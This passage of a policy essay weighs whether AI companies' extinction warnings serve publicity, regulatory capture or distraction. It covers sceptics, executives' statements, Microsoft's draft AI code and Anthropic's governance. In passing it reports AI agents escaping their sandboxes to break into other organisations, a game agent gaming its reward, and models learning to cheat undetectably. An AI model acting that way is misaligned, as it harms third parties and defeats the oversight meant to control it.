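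The experts agreed more about methods. In 15 of the 17 interviews they named agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Some examples involve safety, such as Anthropic publishing its own policy for handling the risks of more capable models and several companies making voluntary commitments at the White House. According to one expert, announcements like these "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. In other examples, companies argued against regulation, telling officials that it would make the United States lose the race with China, or that open-source software drives economic growth. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

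*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the press. The researchers collected 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 cases that matched one of 27 patterns of capture. Attempts to control the narrative were among the most common, and their dominant message was that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Birhane and colleagues are severe critics of the industry, so they had no reason to overlook companies frightening governments into action. But their count combines many companies, so a minority could still use alarm to get the rules it wants.

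Recent history also offers some evidence against the Stigler version. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, would also try to influence a regulator and would cause just as much trouble.

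Accusations of capture can also serve the interests of those who make them. Wei and colleagues question whether some of these accusations are sincere, and cite statements by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta.

### Distraction

According to the distraction explanation, the more attention the press and lawmakers give to extinction, the less they have for discrimination, deepfakes and surveillance, so laws about products already on sale get weaker or come later. The companies benefit because these laws would cost them money now, whereas a law about superintelligence might cost them nothing for years.

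In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He recounts that the executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, worried that the government might curb smoking because of new scientific findings. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives pursue the same purpose with a new strategy, talking about enormous future harm so that present harm seems small.

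His main example is the AI Act. In 2021, the European Commission's documents on the risks of AI didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement published that May, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, and he doubts that they planned this at a secret meeting.

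The order of events fits his theory, but other lobbying, which did not depend on fear of extinction, could have produced the same result. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues described direct attempts to weaken the Act through a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold for counting a model as advanced. They mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and a co-founder of the start-up Mistral, who lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. Lobbyists in Europe also appealed to national interests.

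The tobacco comparison can also be used against the view that the warnings serve the companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. Kayser-Bril agrees and adds that even the nuclear industry did so. If AI companies are using warnings about their own products as a strategy, it is therefore one that no industry has tried before. The parts of the AI industry that call the danger unproven most resemble the cigarette makers of 1953.

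Sarah Shoker, who used to work for OpenAI, makes a more modest version of the argument. She told the Associated Press that a conversation about unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than one about data centres and the environment, mass surveillance, AI in warfare or uncontrolled hacking incidents. That the subject is convenient doesn't show that anyone chose it for that reason.

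Swoboda and colleagues tried to turn the distraction argument into explicit premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate.
- It lets companies direct public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The final premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harm. Risto Uuk and his co-authors found little support for most of the argument. ChatGPT, for instance, probably caused both the boom in investment and the rise in worry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The final premise also assumes that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another. Uuk and his co-authors accept that some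 distraction is possible, but they think worry about extinction may strengthen the case for regulation in general. They aren't neutral either, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

### An experimental test

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction explanation on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style consistent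 across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms, participants who have just read about extinction should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
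|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 on a 10-point scale (borderline); likelihood up 0.36 (not significant after correction) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 on a 5-point scale, impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on 10-point scales (none significant after correction) |

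The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports the distraction explanation, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't reappear in the larger June study. The headlines did raise the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. Whichever headlines they had read, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

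This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who worries about extinction stops caring about deepfakes. But reading five headlines is much less exposure than three years of news coverage, and participants could rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them. Legislators have limited time. A committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence can't use it to discuss biased hiring software, even if all its members care deeply about both. Companies also influence committees through meetings, witnesses and draft laws, which the experiment didn't include. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying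 that the debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Some direct evidence about legislators comes from *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the reports of AI committees in 18 American states, every state that had published one. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, and misinformation in 44%. None of the reports discussed the possibility of an AI system pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48% of the academic papers used for comparison did. The reports don't mention extinction, so concern about it can hardly have crowded out present harms in them.

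If companies shaped the state reports, the evidence suggests they did it by talking about AI's benefits rather than by warning about its risks. The reports covered benefits in more depth than risks, and companies were often well represented among the people the committees heard. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

Members of Congress have heard far more about extinction, but they still seem to worry about other harms from AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that the conversation at a House roundtable in April 2026 turned to existential risk. Members also asked about civil servants who might give chatbots sensitive government data, and about AI systems that make pornographic images of real people. One roundtable is weak evidence of which bills will pass. A proper test would track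 hearings, staff time and bills over several years, and check whether attention to present harms fell when attention to extinction rose.

Warnings about extinction may not be an effective distraction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A cynical company could see some advantage in a fear that people find hard to act on, but it would benefit more if people weren't afraid of AI at all.

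### Where the explanations conflict

The three explanations require the warnings to have different effects. If the aim is publicity, customers must still feel safe enough to buy. Regulatory capture requires legislators to be alarmed enough to pass a law, while distraction requires them to be alarmed about the future but relaxed about the products on sale now. A company can't easily give each audience a different message, because a bank choosing a model can read what its maker told the Senate.

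Critics disagree about whether the companies' warnings are meant to bring in regulators or keep them out, and they often overlook this conflict. The same warning can't have both as its main purpose. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, says that executives want to make their software look more capable than it is and to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies write. Executives could have both motives, but the second is a gamble, because frightened lawmakers may prefer to write the rules themselves. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute takes almost the opposite view of the warnings' purpose. It treats them as an old sales tactic, known since the 1970s as "fear, uncertainty and doubt", that helps keep regulators away.

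One message could serve all three purposes, or come close. A company can say that its current product is safe, that future models or its rivals' models are dangerous, and that it is the right firm to manage the transition. Ng describes such a pitch. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) found something like it in 75 safety documents from three large AI companies. The companies described the risks as broad and urgent, and relied on their own committees and monitoring and on selective calls for regulation. The paper concludes that this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. Because the study is a close reading of public documents, it can show how the language works more easily than why the companies chose it.

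A company following this script would place the danger in the future or in another company's laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic departed from it in July 2026, when they disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations. Under the publicity explanation, these disclosures advertised the models' hacking ability. Shoker, however, lists hacking incidents among the subjects the industry would rather avoid. Anyone who accepts both explanations has to decide which one applied when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

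## The view that the danger is exaggerated

Much of the industry does not warn about AGI, and some of its best-known figures see even the Hugging Face break-in as an engineering lapse. Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test their models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the worries "made up", as Martindale (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*.

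### What current systems lack

LeCun thinks today's AI is too limited for the catastrophes people describe. At an event in Seoul on October 12, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that outside mathematics and software development, AI mostly plays back knowledge people have accumulated. It doesn't understand the physical world well, and it would need a new design to predict what happens next the way a person does. Developers can also fine-tune a language model not to give dangerous answers. Because AI improves gradually in many separate areas, LeCun doesn't believe a superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

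The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He calls the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because software is not alive and has no wants. But the agent in the racing game wasn't alive either, and it still circled for points instead of finishing the race. "Doing exactly what they've been asked to do" also describes Bostrom's paper-clip machine. LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the break-in, but the people who built the sandboxes that failed run some of the best-funded laboratories in the world.

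LeCun's two exceptions matter because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. According to 虎嗅网's *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Amodei argued in September for slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI now helps to build more capable AI. A system could speed up that process even if it couldn't do simple physical tasks such as pouring a glass of water.

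David Sacks argued in August 2025 that if self-improvement worked as people feared, the leading company's models should have pulled away from everyone else's. Instead, the best models performed about equally well and kept overtaking each other. This is a good argument because anyone can check it, and it will fail if one laboratory's lead starts to grow with each new model.

Huang's main complaint is about evidence. Asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, he said that a number isn't scientific "just because it comes from a scientist". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) adds that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". But in a television interview quoted in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), Huang put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0%. An estimate of zero is harder to defend than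 a low one, and he cites no research for it either.

Jacob Coxon had said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but someone can agree with Huang about 2030 and still worry about later dates, such as 2045. Many people who reject Coxon's claim still worry about AI, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies. He argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that the constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse.

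### What fear and delay cost

The sceptics also think warnings do damage. Huang worries that young people will skip college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. LeCun says the warnings terrify the public and hurt the industry. Neither offers much evidence of how large these effects are, but they are right that a false alarm does harm.

Slowing AI could do more harm than it prevents. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". AI might help to find a cancer drug or make a poor country richer, and the deaths of people waiting for those benefits matter as much as deaths in an accident. They are easier to overlook because nobody knows which of them AI would have prevented.

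The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A year's delay would then mean a million more deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly one in 8,000. The superforecasters mentioned earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and a year's delay would only have to remove about a thirtieth of that risk.

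Andreessen could accept the arithmetic and deny that a delay would make anyone safer. If researchers learn to control AI mostly by building it and watching it fail, a year without new models might teach them little. Huang similarly argued in September that AI, like cars, can become safer as it advances, and said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Waiting for actual harm works well for dangers that start small, but not for one that can't be undone, since regulation would come too late to prevent it.

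Huang says that existing law should apply to companies in the meantime, and that those calling for new rules are really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". That accusation doesn't fit Amodei's proposals for compulsory outside testing very well. Huang's position is surprisingly close to that of Lina Khan and Dave Karpf, who also want the government to enforce existing law, though they trust the industry much less.

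### Openness and China

Another argument is that restricting AI is dangerous because it would leave a few organizations in control of the most powerful systems. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, contrasts LeCun's open-source approach with Amodei's call for strict regulation. If anyone can download a model, outside researchers can look for its faults, a hospital can defend itself with the same tools its attackers use, and no single company or government controls the answers everyone gets from AI.

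The argument for open models is a strong reply to the fear of concentrated power. It is a weaker reply to the fear of misuse, because a terrorist can also download the model and its developer can't take it back. As for loss of control, openness makes it easier both to study a model's safeguards and to remove them.

Andreessen's 2023 essay ends with the risk he considers greatest, that China wins in AI. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS", and refused to hold back American companies. The argument is that if the United States alone slows down, the world still gets dangerous AI, but from a government with less respect for freedom. Martindale reports that the Chinese authorities dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering, which gives little reason to think they were about to slow down.

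But this is an argument for accepting the danger, and it works even if nobody has exaggerated the danger. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has called AI an existential risk, mostly because of what malicious people might do with it. He still wants the United States to race China because he thinks a lead of a few months could be a "profound advantage". The argument also doesn't rebut Amodei's position, since he wants to coordinate with China rather than slow down alone.

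### What the sceptics have to sell

Huang told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him, so the people giving them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what those were. The same suspicion applies to Huang, since selling AI chips has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. In May 2025, he also called American limits on chip exports to China a failure, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He may be right, but he also has a commercial interest in selling Nvidia's chips there.

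Nvidia can make money from fear as well. According to Scribner, Huang has suggested that some of the talk of doom is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry. On September 28, Nvidia launched a cybersecurity product, the Open Agent Safety Platform. Hong (2026) explains in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that one part keeps AI agents in isolated environments, away from files and passwords they don't need. Another runs on Nvidia processors, monitors the agents from outside and can stop one within milliseconds. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. Since Nvidia can profit from both fear and confidence, its chip sales explain Huang's dislike of a slowdown better than they explain his belief that the world is safe.

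LeCun's interests have changed with his job. Meta gave away the weights of its models while he was its chief AI scientist, and strict rules on open models would have hurt the company. He now runs AMI Labs, which is working on the kind of AI that he says language models can't become. His company is worth more if he is right about their limits. But he has said much the same thing in both jobs, which counts in his favour, as consistency did for Amodei.

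Venture investors have a financial interest through their portfolios. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has backed Mistral, which releases open-weight models. It has also backed OpenAI and xAI, whose heads warn of catastrophe. The firm benefits from light regulation whichever of these companies wins. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

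The sceptics don't agree about their opponents' motives. Huang suspects a hidden purpose, while LeCun calls Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says. LeCun also calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, either the companies aren't issuing the warnings for publicity or they have badly misjudged the effect.

Some sceptics have no model or chips to sell. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Berkeley, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He thinks such talk does serious harm when it dominates public debate. He is also unimpressed by young employees who resign in public, since they get attention and already have their stock options. His criticism is a fair reminder that not everyone who quits gives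 up a fortune, but it doesn't apply to Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his existing equity at risk. Many of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey were sceptical too, so both sides include plenty of people without a financial stake.

### What the heads of the largest companies say

If the whole industry had invented AGI risk to enrich itself, its richest companies ought to be promoting it. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since ChatGPT's release.

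| Company | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. April 2024: nothing planned for the next year comes close to an existential risk |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, chairman | 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped" |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy, chief executive | April 2024: praises AI's benefits to shareholders and does not mention extinction |
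| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | June 2023: "not at all worried about AGI showing up" |
| Apple | Tim Cook | June 2023: asked about extinction, calls for regulation but does not answer the question |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | November 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work" |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | April 2023: the downside is that humanity at some point "loses control" of the technology |

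Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology company to say outright that AI threatens humanity's existence. Bill Gates signed the 2023 extinction statement, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020. Most of the people who warned of the danger ran specialised AI companies, and even they had become more optimistic. Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go with AI.

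Lovely also looked at what executives reportedly say in private. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, with LeCun and other Facebook researchers there for support, and asked him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would come to see companies like Facebook as dangerous. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accepts that AI could replace humanity but sees this as the next step in evolution, and has called efforts to prevent it "speciesist".

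The pattern is strong evidence against a single industry plot. Companies with far more money and lobbyists than OpenAI were telling the public not to worry, and one of them had tried to quieten the best-known person who disagreed. The pattern is much weaker evidence about the motives of the specialised companies. A small laboratory might gain from a warning that would only hurt a company selling phones or advertising, so each group could still be saying what suits it. The groups also share owners, so Microsoft profits if fear makes OpenAI look important, regardless of what Nadella says about it.

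By the autumn of 2026, the pattern held only in part. Huang had become blunter, telling Axios in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". Altman and Amodei had resumed their warnings, and Musk joined their calls for a slower pace, as Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Microsoft was the clearest exception, with Nadella backing "deliberate pacing" at the frontier and independent evaluators working inside the companies on September 13. Lovely's quotations from Meta, Amazon and Apple are at least two years old, so they are weak evidence of where those companies stand now.

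A company's size therefore predicts its position less well than it did in 2024, and what it sells may be a better guide. Martindale found that Western frontier developers favoured outside governance and that supporters of open-weight models were much less keen on it. The companies are now arguing with each other in public about whether to slow down, which is still evidence against the theory of a single plot.

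### Microsoft's middle position

A company can take control of AI seriously without predicting a catastrophe. The day after Nadella's post, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for the models it builds itself. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the company had worked on the draft for five to six months, so the work began before the Hugging Face break-in. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

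Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, hide its reasoning or widen its own goals. It must communicate in ways people can understand, and it must not imitate consciousness or encourage emotional dependence. Microsoft also says it will accept less general and less autonomous AI rather than pursue a superintelligence that might escape its limits.

The most interesting rule in Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct is that any violation counts as a failure. Developers usually reward a model for completing a task, so a model may learn to break rules when that helps it finish the job. Cancelling the reward for a violation removes this incentive, but only if the developer notices the violation. A model that is rewarded for undetected cheating may learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human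 Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These rules address much of what worries Amodei, but Microsoft presents them as requirements for a good product. 虎嗅网 calls the position both a safety stance and a very practical business strategy. Before giving an AI agent access to its records, a bank or hospital wants limits on what the agent can open, a log of what it did and a way to stop it, and Microsoft hopes to sell all of these. Nadella also uses "control" in a second sense, arguing that businesses should keep control of their own knowledge and be free to choose between open and closed models. That would protect them from depending on a few AI developers, and it would suit Microsoft, which sells access to many models.

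The vocabulary is also useful against competitors. Two days after releasing the draft, Suleyman said that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He had just told Herrera (2026, *Microsoft AI chief*) that "now's the time" for the top laboratories to coordinate on safety and to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties. Slower progress at the frontier would also give Microsoft's models, which are newer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, more time to catch up.

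Nadella was already speaking this way before the recent alarm. In a February 2023 interview, which a reader transcribed under Lovely's article, he said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that people should start with uses where they are unquestionably in charge. Four months later he said he wasn't worried about AGI. The two statements are compatible, since someone can think a danger is remote and still want to be able to turn the machine off.

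## The view that competition decides, whatever the motive

Nadella, Amodei and Huang disagree about how dangerous AI is, but all three run companies whose income depends on AI becoming more capable. On one view their disagreement hardly matters, because competition determines what a company does and its leaders' beliefs mostly affect how it explains its actions. Some people who hold this view are very worried about AGI and conclude that nobody should rely on the companies to restrain themselves.

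### Why only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

A company that sincerely cares about safety still has to stay near the frontier, or it can't study the newest models, hire the best researchers or get a hearing from governments. Staying there takes a huge amount of computing power, which only the biggest technology companies and a few large investors can finance. Those backers can invest elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, could support a different laboratory or expand its own. Microsoft would be foolish to spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for the good of humanity, so the developer has to convince it that this won't happen. The surest way to keep Microsoft convinced is to behave like any other company that wants the largest possible profit. A company that refuses loses its funding, and a less scrupulous one takes its place.

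This view doesn't require anyone to be greedy. A worried chief executive can reason that worthwhile safety research requires a frontier model, and a frontier model requires money, so every compromise seems to serve the mission. The view also allows for plenty of useful safety work, because customers want reliable models that follow instructions. But where safety and profit conflict, it predicts that companies will resist laws that could bind them, rewrite their own safety rules, and keep an unusual corporate structure only until it costs investors money.

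Anthropic's finances show how strong the pressure can be. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's signed commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal more than 13 years of sales at that rate. Some of the company's funding also depends on growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. If Anthropic slowed down and its revenue fell short, it could lose funding and still owe the payments it has committed to.

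Zinner points out that suppliers may have such rights without ever using them to put pressure on Anthropic. The company also has a lot of cash: Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in October, and a share sale in November added about $117 billion, while about $71 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. No single backer could ruin Anthropic next month by withholding money. Over a longer period, the pressure comes largely from Anthropic's own orders, since it has bought capacity years ahead and now has to earn enough to pay for it. Its leaders chose to place those orders, but will have less freedom later as a result.

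### A two-company race

Companies can push each other to go faster even if their investors are patient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B each decide once, in secret, whether to slow down or race. They share a market worth 100 points, and if only one races, it gets 80. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and a single racer creates most of the danger. A's payoff is its share of the market, minus the chance of a catastrophe times how bad A's leaders think it would be.

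| What they do | A's market share | Chance of catastrophe | A's payoff if a catastrophe costs 200 | A's payoff if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 2% | 46 | 30 |
| A races, B slows down | 80 | 8% | 64 | 0 |
| A slows down, B races | 20 | 8% | 4 | −60 |
| Both race | 50 | 10% | 30 | −50 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, company A does better by racing whatever company B does. A gets 64 instead of 46 if B slows down, and 30 instead of 4 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30, although both would prefer the 46 they could get by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise. They need somebody who can punish cheating, such as a government.

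If the leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points, A would rather slow down as long as B does too, but it still races if B races. The companies then need to trust each other, and outside inspectors who could confirm that both had slowed down might be enough to solve that problem. A would slow down alone only if the loss were above 1,500 points. The leaders' concern therefore changes what they do only when it crosses a threshold. Leaders who came to see a catastrophe as a loss of 400 points instead of 100 would keep racing.

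The result depends on several assumptions. A company that races alone has to win a lot of customers, so the dilemma gets weaker if customers or researchers prefer a careful company. The result also assumes that each company decides once, in secret. Real companies decide again with every model and can see much of what their rivals release, so A could slow down for two months and speed up again if B didn't follow. But a third or fourth company makes any agreement harder, particularly if it is in another country. The payoffs also have to be those of whoever controls the company. If investors can overrule the leaders, the leaders' fear of catastrophe may not count for much.

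The companies' public statements fit the model. Amodei's proposed limits depend on coordination across the industry, as Umoh noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, and Altman has suggested that the leading companies are discussing collective action. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will let outside evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, but will slow down only if they do. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. An offer to slow down if everybody else does would make sense at 200 points and at 1,000, so we can infer little from it about how worried the company is.

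### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to give somebody other than investors the last word. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people "guardians" and found only one earlier example of this arrangement. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Against the directors' wishes, Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

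OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it couldn't make anybody else stay. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, so the directors risked being left in control of very little. They gave in, and most of them lost their seats. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have harmed it.

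The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman is the best single piece of evidence that competition decides. The board had formal authority, but the employees could walk out and a rich company was ready to hire them. Still, the conflict wasn't purely between safety and profit, because safety was reportedly only part of the reason for the dismissal, and former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. Employees may have been defending a boss they liked as well as their shares. The directors were also willing to risk the whole company, although guardians are usually criticized for giving in to investors too easily, so incentives explain their defeat much better than their decision to dismiss him.

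OpenAI still needed capital, and in October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security matters, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of Fried and Reiter's paper.

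These powers are strong on paper, but nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so the people meant to restrain the company are mostly the people who run it. Fried also says that Altman chose the current board. He wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the state attorneys general who oversee the arrangement to change it if it kept the company from getting a good price for its shares. If OpenAI lists its shares and leaves the Foundation's powers alone, that will count somewhat against the view that competition decides.

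### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was also a public benefit corporation, but its founders didn't think this was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of such a company to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

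Critics doubted that the Trust had much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter report that, as of May 2026, a super-majority of stockholders could abolish it. They call this a "kill switch" and think it makes trustees less likely to do something reckless, but also less able to protect the public. The Trust also didn't always use the power it had. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei able to break ties.

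In October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the disclosure document for a first sale of shares to the US public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
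| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which elects the three directors the Trust doesn't choose, so they can win those elections by themselves. They wanted the extra votes partly as protection from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can take part in general votes. The founders' majority ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon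 Musk*). Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*).

Although the Trust is protected from investors, Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. The Trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz thinks its four current trustees look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Their careers support his view, since they are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

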